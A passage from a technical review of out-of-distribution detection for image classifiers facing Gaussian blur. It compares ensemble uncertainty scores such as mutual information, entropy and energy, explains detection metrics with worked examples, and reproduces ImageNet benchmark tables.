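Mutual information makes intuitive sense as the outlier score. Training pushes all the networks toward the same answers on familiar pictures but constrains their answers much less elsewhere, so they should disagree most on outliers. Predictive entropy also rises for ordinary pictures that are ambiguous, but mutual information should not.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on photographs. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine sets of outliers, none of them made by corrupting the test pictures. The outliers included other ImageNet classes, plants from the iNaturalist collection, textures, medical images and random noise. The table gives AUROC averaged over all nine sets, and separately for the similar ImageNet classes and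 for iNaturalist:

| Networks | Score | All nine sets | Similar ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Top probability | 0.845 | 0.776 | 0.884 |
| One | Entropy | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| One | Energy | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.908 |
| Five | Top probability | 0.867 | 0.793 | 0.900 |
| Five | Predictive entropy | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Five | Average entropy | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
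| Five | Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Five | Average energy | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

Mutual information did worse on average than the entropy of a single network, despite using five times the computation. Average entropy, which does not measure disagreement, did about as well as predictive entropy.

Xia and Bouganis attribute this to how the two parts of the entropy interact. Mutual information can be high only if the networks disagree confidently, and on most outliers each network is already unsure. In the third pair of predictions in the worked example, the two networks prefer different classes, but both are so unsure that their mutual information is only 0.007. Suppose those predictions came from a heavily blurred photograph of a terrier, and the confident disagreement came from a difficult sharp photograph. The blurred photograph would look more like an outlier than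 the sharp one by predictive entropy, but much less like one by mutual information.

Xia and Bouganis tested whether mutual information helps distinguish outliers from familiar pictures with the same average entropy. Its distribution was almost identical for the two groups, apart from slightly higher values on textures. Abe and colleagues had reported a similar pattern but drew different conclusions from it.

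The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of outliers chosen because a ResNet classified them confidently. Mutual information was the best score there, probably because confident networks can still predict different classes. But ImageNet-O is an unusual test for a ResNet-50, which did worst of the 525 classifiers that Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) compared on it in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*.

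### Energy

Energy is a score computed from the logits z instead of the probabilities:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Energy is roughly minus the largest logit, so it is high when no class gets a large logit. An image with logits of 5, 2 and 1 has an energy of −5.07, and one with logits of 3, 0 and −1 has an energy of −3.07. Both get the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output. Their entropy is therefore the same, but the second image has higher energy and so ranks as more likely to be an outlier. Energy could help detect blurred images if blur weakens the features that the last layer responds to and so lowers the logits.

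An ensemble's energy score is the average of the energies computed separately for each network. This score had the best average AUROC in the comparison, 0.902, and Xia and Bouganis use the result to support a different account of why ensembles help. Each network, with a threshold on its score, is a classifier that sorts images into familiar and unfamiliar. Different networks make different mistakes at this task, so averaging their scores cancels some mistakes, just as averaging their predictions cancels some wrong labels.

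Their formal argument models the probability that an image is an outlier as aU + b, where U is the detector's score. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged detector's log loss is never higher than the average log loss of the individual detectors. The inequality does not guarantee a higher AUROC, which depends only on how the images are ranked, but AUROC did improve on average for top probability, entropy and energy.

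Energy did worse than entropy on the similar ImageNet classes, both with one network and with five. Galil and colleagues found that the largest logit, a score closely related to energy, did worse than the top probability for most of their classifiers. But it improved detection by 10.6 percent for one large vision transformer, which had the best detection performance in the study. The size of the logits seems to carry useful information in some networks and mostly noise in others, so developers have little basis for predicting how energy will perform on blurred pictures without testing it.

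### The gain from entropy and the gain from dropout

Studies often compare MC dropout scored by predictive entropy with a single network scored by its top probability, so both the prediction method and the score differ. Galil and colleagues separated the two effects by also scoring a single ordinary forward pass by its entropy.

Their outliers were pictures from ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000. For each classifier, they sorted these classes by the average confidence it gave to 150 pictures of each, then formed 11 groups of 1,000 classes each, from the easiest to detect to the hardest. They tested on 50 other pictures per class. They call the groups severity levels, but these are unrelated to corruption severity.

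The entropy of the averaged prediction from 30 dropout passes detected outliers better than the top probability from one ordinary pass, especially at the easier levels. When Galil and colleagues used entropy for the ordinary pass too, the 30 passes gave only a slight improvement at most levels, with large gains or losses for a few networks. Much of the apparent benefit of MC dropout can therefore come from using entropy, which needs no extra passes.

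Galil and colleagues rebuilt the groups for every combination of classifier and score, so that each score was tested on the classes hardest for it. The outliers therefore differed somewhat between scores, which makes small differences in the results hard to interpret. Entropy also did no better than the top probability for the median classifier at three of the harder levels.

### Newer evidence on disagreement

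More recent work has not settled on one score. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) detects outliers by mutual information, and *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) calls it the more informative score for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. In the second paper, average mutual information was 3.4 times as high on outliers as on familiar images for the proposed method, and 3.2 times as high for a deep ensemble. These ratios of averages do not show how much the scores of the two groups overlap.

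*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) reports that mutual information performs best, but its main detection table compares mutual information only with other measures of disagreement. Each measure comes from a different loss: log loss gives mutual information, squared error gives the variance of the class probabilities, and counting wrong labels gives a measure that is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class. With CIFAR-100 images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 ensemble, their AUROCs were 0.860, 0.852 and 0.762, respectively. This is a good reason to prefer mutual information to the other two, but it doesn't show that mutual information beats predictive entropy.

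Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, did make that comparison, using ensembles of ten networks and 16 pairs of small-image datasets. A measure of disagreement was best for only one pair. The two best scores overall were predictive entropy and a pairwise version of it, the average cross-entropy between the networks' predictions:

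$$-\frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k} \ln p_{j,k} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k \left( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln p_{j,k} \right)$$

Gillis and Trappenberg list the computation for this score as growing with the square of M, but computing the right-hand side takes about as much work as computing mutual information. A more serious problem is that the score has no upper limit, so a single network that gives almost zero probability to a class the others favour can dominate the result.

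Schweighofer and colleagues got a different result when they separated clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones, averaging over the 15 main corruption types, which do not include Gaussian blur. Disagreement was a better signal than the other scores at intermediate severities, but the other scores did equally well at severity 5. This may be because moderate corruption leaves each network fairly confident, so the networks can still disagree, while strong corruption makes them all uncertain. If so, mutual information is more useful for mild blur than for the heavy blur in the main ImageNet test.

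Aldomà and colleagues found weaker separation when they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images. Clean and noisy images had very similar mutual information, even as the noise grew stronger. Their networks classified only about 68 percent of clean images correctly, so the result may not hold for more accurate networks. The paper also cites a benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues as further evidence that average entropy can detect outliers better than disagreement.

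### Scores based on sets of predictions

Another approach replaces the average with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. It contains every distribution that keeps each class's probability between the lowest and highest values that any network gives that class. In the worked example, where two networks confidently disagree, the first two classes can each have any probability from 0.05 to 0.90, while the third stays at 0.05.

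Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, computed three scores from such sets and three from the predictions themselves. Both groups used identical predictions, so differences in the networks could not affect the comparison. The table gives AUROC averaged over six methods, including deep ensembles, MC dropout and SVI, for corrupted pictures of ships and for house numbers as outliers to CIFAR-10:

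| Score | What it measures | Corrupted ships | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Average KL divergence from the predictions to their average | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| Label-wise variance | Variance of each class probability, added up | 0.830 | 0.769 |
| Wasserstein distance | Total distance from the predictions to the closest single distribution | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| Entropy difference | Highest minus lowest entropy in the set | 0.793 | 0.780 |
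| Generalized Hartley | Probability the set leaves undivided within groups of classes, with more weight for larger groups | 0.856 | 0.830 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Widest gap between the highest and lowest probability of any group of classes | 0.846 | 0.804 |

The best and worst scores on corrupted ships are both set-based, so using a set does not help by itself. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion across their other tests. Label-wise variance is slightly better than mutual information here, whereas Hofman and colleagues found the same quantity, their squared-error measure, slightly worse. Such small differences probably depend on the networks and datasets.

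The generalized Hartley score is impractical for ImageNet because it sums over all 2^K groups of K classes, and 2^1,000 has 302 digits. Maximum mean imprecision has an upper bound that is fast to compute, and Wasserstein distance does not need the set. Wang and colleagues did not test predictive entropy, so it is unclear whether any of these scores improves on it.

### Adding the probability of the picture

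All these scores come from a predictive distribution p(y | x, D), which describes the label y given the picture x and the training data D, and so takes for granted that the picture is a valid input. As a remedy, Aldomà and colleagues propose modelling the joint distribution of pictures and labels:

$$p(x, y \mid D) = p(x \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D)$$

The factor p(x | D), which represents "domain uncertainty", would be low for a picture unlike the training data, even if every network were confident about the label.

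One experiment tested the potential benefit by mixing CIFAR-10 pictures with 20 percent house numbers and removing the least trusted pictures first. Mutual information gave the poorest results on the remaining pictures, while average entropy and the top probability did better. Multiplying the top probability by the true p(x) did much better than all three. But the true p(x) is available only in an artificial experiment, so this result is an upper limit on what a real system could achieve.

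Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that estimating p(x) is the main difficulty. Generative models sometimes give outliers a higher likelihood than familiar pictures, and they tend to give higher likelihoods to simple images. Blur is a particular concern because it simplifies a picture by removing detail. A generative model trained on sharp photographs might well rate the blurred terrier as more likely than the original. The argument is right about the gap in predictive uncertainty, but the proposed remedy could make detection worse for blurred pictures unless the model corrects for image complexity.

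### Which scores to compute

Predictive entropy is the most sensible main score for heavily blurred pictures. It did well in the direct comparisons, works for a single network as well as an ensemble, and needs no tuning. The top probability, average entropy and mutual information are also worth reporting, since all come from the same predictions. Average energy is also useful, but the developer has to save either it or the logits during the test, because the probabilities alone are not enough to calculate it.

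Running totals of the probabilities, the entropy and the energy are enough to compute all five scores, so there is no need to store every prediction. At four bytes per number, the totals for 100,000 pictures take about 0.4 gigabytes, while storing all the probabilities from 128 passes would take about 51 gigabytes.

A common mistake is to average the entropies of the individual predictions instead of computing the entropy of their average. This removes the disagreement from the score without raising an error. The confident disagreement in the worked example is a good test case, for which the code should return 0.857 for predictive entropy and 0.463 for mutual information. For a single network, mutual information should be zero on every picture, so it cannot be used to compare one network with an ensemble.

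Two methods should always be compared under the same score. In Xia and Bouganis's results, going from one network to five raised average AUROC from 0.886 to 0.902 under energy, and from 0.860 to 0.882 under predictive entropy. Comparing one network under energy (0.886) with five under entropy (0.882) could make the four extra networks look useless.

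## Measuring detection with AUROC, detection accuracy and AUPR

Krishnan and Tickoo report AUROC, detection accuracy and AUPR to summarise how well the outlier scores separate clean test pictures from blurred ones. They follow *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which defines all three metrics.

Eight pictures are enough to work through the definitions. Suppose their predictive entropies are:

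| Group | Entropies |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 2.8 |
| Blurred | 0.8, 1.5, 2.5, 3.1 |

The clean picture at 2.8 might be an ambiguous photograph, and the blurred one at 0.8 might show an object with an unmistakable outline.

### AUROC

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one outlier and one in-distribution picture, in which the outlier has the higher score. Ties count half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{in}} N_{\text{out}}} \sum_{i \in \text{in}} \sum_{j \in \text{out}} \left( \mathbf{1}[u_j > u_i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[u_j = u_i] \right)$$

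The blurred picture at 0.8 scores higher than two clean pictures, those at 1.5 and 2.5 score higher than three each, and the one at 3.1 scores higher than all four. The blurred picture therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 12 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of outliers flagged against the share of clean pictures flagged as the threshold falls. In the example, the curve is at heights of 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1 when the threshold passes the four clean pictures. Each picture accounts for a quarter of the width, so the area is the average of the four heights, which is again 0.75.

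AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every entropy by 100 would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't show where to set the threshold or how precisely it must be set. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) criticise the usual metrics for neglecting the threshold. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which penalises scores that leave in-distribution and out-of-distribution images close together.

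Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020) also object, in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, that AUROC and AUPR measure only relative separation. They compared two versions of a network trained on CIFAR-100, using small ImageNet images as outliers. The AUROCs were 0.922 and 0.945, but the KL divergence between the scores of correctly classified images and those of outliers was 7 for one version and 244 for the other. They computed the divergence and the AUROC from different scores, which may partly explain the contrast.

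Krishnan and Tickoo measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the scores of one group must move to match those of the other. In the example it is (0.6 + 1.0 + 1.6 + 0.3)/4 = 0.875 nats. A wide gap is useful when the threshold may be slightly wrong, but its size also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every entropy doubles the distance, but a developer who also doubled the threshold would flag the same pictures.

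### Detection accuracy and detection error

Detection accuracy is the best average of two shares, the clean pictures kept and the outliers flagged, over all thresholds t:

$$\max_t \; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( P_{\text{in}}(u \le t) + P_{\text{out}}(u > t) \Big)$$

| Threshold between | Clean kept | Blurred flagged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 1/4 | 4/4 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | 2/4 | 4/4 | **0.75** |
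| 0.8 and 0.9 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 and 1.5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | **0.75** |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0.625 |
| 2.5 and 2.8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 2.8 and 3.1 | 4/4 | 1/4 | 0.625 |

Two thresholds give the same detection accuracy of 0.75, but one flags half of the clean images and the other a quarter, a difference that can't be seen from the accuracy alone.

Lee and colleagues call detection accuracy threshold-independent, but only in the sense that nobody has to choose a threshold beforehand. The calculation uses whichever threshold gives the highest accuracy, and finding it requires knowing whether each test image is in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

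Many papers report detection error instead, and they use two definitions. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) takes the lowest error over all thresholds, which is exactly one minus detection accuracy. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses this version. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, instead fix the threshold so that the detector keeps 95 percent of in-distribution pictures:

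$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of outliers kept})$$

Later authors have confused two definitions of detection error. The paper that introduced the detector ODIN measured error at a fixed threshold, one that accepts 95 percent of in-distribution images, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018) credits it with using the lowest error at any threshold. Readers can check which version a paper reports because the fixed-threshold error always equals 2.5 percentage points plus half the percentage of outliers accepted. One detector in the leave-out paper accepted 23.85 percent of outliers, which would give a fixed-threshold error of 14.4 percent, but the paper lists 10.95 percent, so it did not report the fixed-threshold error.

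Detection accuracy, which is measured at the best threshold, can be much higher than accuracy at a fixed threshold. Lee and colleagues used the highest class probability from a CIFAR-10 network to detect images of house numbers, and reported a detection accuracy of 85.1 percent. At the threshold that kept 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images, the detector caught only 32.5 percent of the house numbers, so its average accuracy at that threshold was 63.7 percent.

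### AUPR

Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises both over all thresholds. The usual calculation, average precision, adds up the precision P at each threshold, weighted by how much recall R has risen since the last one:

$$\mathrm{AUPR} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n$$

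Without ties, this is the average of the precisions at the positions where the outliers appear. For AUPR-out, one ranks the eight pictures from the highest entropy down. The blurred ones are in positions 1, 3, 4 and 6:

$$\text{AUPR-out} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left( \tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{6} \right) \approx 0.77$$

For AUPR-in, the clean pictures are the class to find, and one ranks from the lowest entropy up. They are in positions 1, 2, 4 and 7:

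$$\text{AUPR-in} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left( \tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{2} + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{7} \right) \approx 0.83$$

The two values differ because a mistake near the top of a ranking lowers the precision at every later position. In the AUPR-out ranking, the clean picture at 2.8 comes second and lowers three of the four precisions. In the AUPR-in ranking, the first mistake is the blurred picture at 0.8, which comes third, so the first two clean pictures count at full precision.

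AUPR can also differ between software packages, depending on how they compute the area under the curve. In this example, joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives an AUPR-out of 0.73 instead of 0.77. The difference is negligible with 100,000 images.

Unlike AUROC and detection accuracy, AUPR changes with the share of outliers. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) presents this as an advantage when outliers are rare, and tests with one outlier for every five in-distribution pictures. If the example had five copies of each clean picture, AUPR-out would fall from 0.77 to 0.49 and AUPR-in would rise from 0.83 to 0.95. AUROC and detection accuracy would both stay at 0.75.

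A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR about equal to the positive class's share of the test images. Lee and colleagues tested on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 images of house numbers, so guessing would give an AUPR-in of 0.28 and an AUPR-out of 0.72. Using the classifier's highest class probability as the detection score gave 0.854 and 0.940, so AUPR-in improved more over guessing even though it is the lower of the two. In Krishnan and Tickoo's ImageNet test, guessing gives the same AUPR for both measures because the two groups of images are the same size.

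### The false positive rate at 95 percent

Another common metric, the false positive rate at 95 percent true positives, uses a single point on the curve. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution pictures as the positive class, so this rate is the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of clean pictures. With only four clean pictures, it must accept all of them, which requires a threshold of at least 2.8. At 2.8, it also accepts three of the four blurred pictures, so the rate is 0.75.

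*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* makes outliers the positive class. The metric is then the share of clean pictures the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95 percent of outliers. In the example, reaching 95 percent requires a threshold below 0.8, which flags two of the four clean pictures. The same metric on the same eight scores is therefore 0.75 or 0.50 depending on which class is positive, so a paper has to specify its choice.

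This metric can separate methods that AUROC puts close together. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature and changes each picture slightly to raise its top probability, then uses the new top probability as its score. Liang and colleagues compared it with the ordinary top probability on a CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of scenes as outliers:

| Score | AUROC | Outliers kept, at 95% of clean kept | AUPR-in | AUPR-out |
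|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.925 | 40.6% | 0.917 | 0.915 |
| ODIN | 0.937 | 21.3% | 0.912 | 0.949 |

AUROC averages the share of outliers caught over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100 percent, and most of that range has no practical use. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, ODIN missed about half as many outliers. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, so it must have lost some of this advantage elsewhere on the curve. Its lower AUPR-in means that more outliers ranked among the most confident pictures, which suggests that the loss occurred there.

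Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and perturbation size to minimise this same false positive rate on 1,000 held-out images from each out-of-distribution dataset. Some of ODIN's lead on the metric may come from that tuning.

All these metrics need a margin of error, which one can estimate by resampling. Because the clean and blurred groups contain the same photographs, each resample should draw 50,000 photographs at random with replacement and include both versions of each. The spread of the metric over a few hundred resamples gives the margin of error. To compare two methods, one should use the same resamples for both and measure the spread of the difference between their scores.

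### Setting a threshold without outliers

A deployed detector needs one threshold. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which applies outlier detection to arc welding, calls the 95 percent level arbitrary but the choice of threshold critical in practice. A developer can set it from clean pictures alone:

1. Collect clean pictures that played no part in training.
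2. Compute their outlier scores with the exact method that will run in deployment.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5 percent.
4. Sort the scores and use the value that 5 percent of them exceed.

Training images are unsuitable for setting the threshold because a network is usually more certain about them than about new images. The threshold would be too low, and the detector would flag too many clean images. Each method also needs its own threshold, since a deep ensemble's entropies are usually higher than a single network's. Changing the temperature or the number of dropout passes means setting the threshold again.

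The number of images limits how precisely we can estimate the false-alarm rate. With n images and a target rate of α, the standard error is about √(α(1 − α)/n). For a 5 percent rate, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.2 with 10,000. For a 1 percent rate, it is 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 images, almost a third of the rate itself.

This procedure sets only the false-alarm rate. The share of blurred images caught depends on the blur, so the most useful number to report is that share at the chosen threshold for each severity.

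### Why most alarms can be false

According to *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), test sets usually contain equal numbers of in-distribution images and outliers. Few real systems receive images in that proportion.

Suppose a detector is right 92 percent of the time on both groups, about the best detection accuracy Krishnan and Tickoo report for heavy Gaussian blur. If 1 percent of 10,000 pictures are blurred, the detector faces 100 blurred and 9,900 clean ones:

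| | Flagged | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 92 | 8 |
| Clean | 792 | 9,108 |

Only 92 of the 884 alarms are true. For any share π of outliers, catch rate R and false-alarm rate F, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{blurred} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.92}{0.01 \times 0.92 + 0.99 \times 0.08} \approx 0.10$$

With equal numbers of blurred and unblurred pictures, 92 percent of the same detector's alarms would be true. When 1 percent of pictures are blurred, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.9 percent for half of the alarms to be true. That requires a higher threshold, so the detector also catches fewer blurred pictures.

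A detector may still be worthwhile when only 10 percent of its alarms are true. A person would have to review 884 pictures instead of 10,000 and would see 92 of the 100 blurred ones. But if the system rejects flagged pictures automatically, it loses 792 good pictures to stop 92 blurred ones.

### Testing a batch instead of one picture

Some faults affect many pictures at once. A fogged lens, for example, blurs every picture from that camera, and one can detect the change from a batch even when the scores of individual blurred and clear pictures overlap heavily.

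Suppose the threshold flags 5 percent of clean pictures. A batch of 200 independent clean pictures would average 10 flags, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. If a developer set an alarm to go off at 20 flags, about one clean batch in 375 would trigger it by chance. Now suppose mild blur raises the flag rate from 5 to 15 percent. The detector would still miss 85 percent of blurred pictures, but a fully blurred batch would average 30 flags and trigger the alarm about 98 percent of the time.

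Counting flags ignores how high each score is. One can instead compare the batch's average entropy with that of clean pictures, or use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of scores. If blur only raises scores, detection accuracy is (1 + D)/2, where D is this statistic for clean and blurred scores. In the eight-picture example, D is 0.5, so detection accuracy is 0.75.

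Batch tests don't identify which pictures are bad, and they are unlikely to detect a problem when only a few are. With two heavily blurred pictures in a batch of 200, the expected number of flags rises only from 10 to about 12. The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent, but 200 consecutive video frames may all show one difficult scene. A change in subject can also trigger the alarm, for example if users start uploading dog breeds that are hard to tell apart.

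### Scoring outliers and mistakes together

A system has to avoid acting on misclassified clean images as well as on outliers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that the same AUROC formula can measure how well it detects these errors. Only the labels change, with misclassified images replacing the outliers and correctly classified images replacing the in-distribution group.

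A method can improve at detecting out-of-distribution images without improving at detecting misclassified ones. Nandy and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-100 network with one also trained on outliers, using the highest class probability as the detection score. AUROC for detecting small ImageNet images rose from 0.688 to 0.892, but AUROC for detecting misclassified CIFAR-100 images fell slightly, from 0.868 to 0.864.

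Krishnan and Tickoo use the counts from their AvU ratio to check how uncertainty relates to mistakes. They compute the proportion of wrong predictions that are uncertain, n_IU/(n_IC + n_IU), and the proportion of certain predictions that are right, n_AC/(n_AC + n_IC). They plot both over a range of uncertainty thresholds for images with Gaussian blur at severity 3. The plots show whether uncertainty identifies mistakes on blurred images, but they don't test whether it separates blurred images from clean ones.

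In March 2026, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, proposed measuring both tasks together with two scores, one for outliers and one for mistakes. The system accepts a picture only if it passes a threshold on each. An acceptance is good if the picture is in-distribution and its label is right. Precision is the share of accepted pictures that are good acceptances, and recall divides the good acceptances by all in-distribution pictures. Their metric DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring, is the best F1 over all pairs of thresholds:

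$$\text{DS-F1} = \max_{\tau_{\text{OOD}},\, \tau_{\text{ID}}} \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the eight-picture example, suppose the classifier mislabels only the clean picture with entropy 2.8. Using entropy alone, the best threshold is 0.9, which accepts three correctly labelled clean pictures and one blurred picture with entropy 0.8. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.75. If a second score rejected the blurred picture but kept the three clean ones, precision would be 1 and F1 would rise to 0.86.

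A companion metric, DS-AURC, summarizes performance over a range of operating points. Coverage is the share of in-distribution images accepted, and risk is the share of accepted images that are outliers or have wrong labels. DS-AURC is the area under the curve of the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of coverage, so lower values are better. With entropy alone, the risk in the example is zero up to 50 percent coverage, 1/4 at 75 percent and 4/7 at full coverage.

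Joint metrics can settle comparisons in which the separate metrics conflict. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network normally and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into each other. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. The normally trained network scored better on both joint metrics.

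DS-F1 has the same weakness as detection accuracy, because its definition uses the best thresholds for the test set. Li and colleagues also measured what happens with thresholds chosen on other data. They chose them with CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers, then tested with handwritten digits:

| Scores used | F1, thresholds from validation data | F1, best thresholds on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake score only | 24.4 | 27.2 |
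| Outlier score only | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using both scores helped in each column, but with thresholds chosen on validation data, the gain over the better single score was only 1.1 points. The choice of thresholds changed the result by 5.9 points. Under the official definition, two scores can't do worse than one, because the search can always set one threshold so low that it rejects nothing. An improvement in DS-F1 is therefore weak evidence that a second score would help in practice.

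On ImageNet, adding another detector to the top probability improved DS-F1 only slightly. The score rose from 70.55 to at most 70.70 on outliers similar to ImageNet pictures, and from 79.05 to at most 79.60 on more distant ones. DS-AURC improved more, falling from 98 to 77 (in thousandths) on distant outliers with the best detector.

Both metrics also depend on the classifier's accuracy, because recall counts misclassified clean images as losses. A network with 76 percent accuracy can't exceed a DS-F1 of about 86 percent, however good its uncertainty estimates are. This dependence is reasonable for judging a whole system but makes both metrics less suitable for comparing uncertainty estimates alone.

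Both metrics also count every accepted blurred picture as a failure, even if the classifier labels it correctly, as it may with a lightly blurred terrier. One could instead pool the clean and blurred pictures and count only wrong labels as failures. The two methods would agree on most blurred pictures at severity 5, where most labels are wrong, but could disagree on most of them at severity 1.

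## Results on ImageNet under heavy Gaussian blur

Krishnan and Tickoo compared eight methods on ImageNet with Gaussian blur at severity 5, using ResNet-50 networks and predictive entropy as the outlier score. Their method, SVI with AvUC, did best on all four metrics, and the ordinary single network did worst. The metrics in the table are percentages. The last column shows the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 images, half clean and half blurred, calculated from detection accuracy at each method's best threshold.

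| Method | AUROC | Detection accuracy | AUPR-in | AUPR-out | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.36 | 86.08 | 92.82 | 93.71 | 139 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 93.71 | 86.47 | 93.21 | 94.01 | 135 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.49 | 88.82 | 95.31 | 95.64 | 112 |
| MC dropout | 96.38 | 89.98 | 96.16 | 96.67 | 100 |
| SVI | 96.40 | 90.03 | 95.97 | 96.83 | 100 |
| SVI, temperature scaling | 96.61 | 90.45 | 96.24 | 96.98 | 96 |
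| SVI with AvUTS | 96.89 | 90.93 | 96.58 | 97.19 | 91 |
| SVI with AvUC | 97.60 | 92.07 | 97.39 | 97.85 | 79 |

The methods look closer by AUROC than by errors. SVI with AvUC has an AUROC only 4.2 points higher than the single network's, but it makes 43 percent fewer errors. The ensemble makes 27 fewer errors per thousand than the single network, and MC dropout makes 39 fewer.

MC dropout and plain SVI differ by only 0.02 AUROC points, which could easily be due to chance in which images were sampled. With 50,000 images in each group, the sampling error of an AUROC near 96 is about 0.06 points, by a standard approximation that ignores the pairing of clean and blurred copies. The 0.9-point gap between the ensemble and MC dropout is too large to explain this way.

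SVI separated the entropies of clean and blurred images more widely than dropout did. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was 2.73 for the single network, 3.02 for the ensemble, 3.28 for dropout, 3.73 for SVI and 4.29 for SVI with AvUC.

### Fifteen other corruptions

An appendix reports the same test for 15 other corruptions at severity 5. The table lists AUROC for six of the methods, with the best in bold, and includes the average over all 16 corruptions.

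| Corruption | Single | Ensemble | MC dropout | SVI | SVI with AvUTS | SVI with AvUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 93.36 | 95.49 | 96.38 | 96.40 | 96.89 | **97.60** |
| Defocus blur | 94.04 | 95.74 | 96.26 | 95.88 | 96.68 | **97.18** |
| Frosted glass | 94.96 | 96.48 | 96.06 | 96.90 | 97.37 | **97.85** |
| Zoom blur | 89.92 | 92.12 | 90.47 | 90.65 | 91.56 | **93.87** |
| Gaussian noise | 92.36 | **97.78** | 91.27 | 95.83 | 96.37 | 97.46 |
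| Shot noise | 90.38 | **97.15** | 90.31 | 95.17 | 95.57 | 96.72 |
| Impulse noise | 92.15 | **97.64** | 92.10 | 95.39 | 96.01 | 97.14 |
| Speckle noise | 87.32 | **93.17** | 88.54 | 90.28 | 90.58 | 91.84 |
| Fog | 89.15 | 91.45 | 91.83 | 90.20 | **93.01** | 91.46 |
| Frost | 88.67 | 90.90 | 90.53 | 90.60 | 91.74 | **92.19** |
| Brightness | 70.58 | 71.97 | 73.73 | 72.77 | **75.08** | 74.61 |
| Contrast | 98.82 | 99.40 | 99.41 | 98.92 | 99.45 | **99.48** |
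| Elastic stretching | 88.15 | **91.03** | 87.73 | 89.63 | 90.84 | 90.82 |
| Pixelation | 81.52 | 87.80 | 88.03 | 87.98 | 87.19 | **90.04** |
| Saturation | 74.37 | 76.70 | 75.70 | 77.21 | 78.05 | **78.71** |
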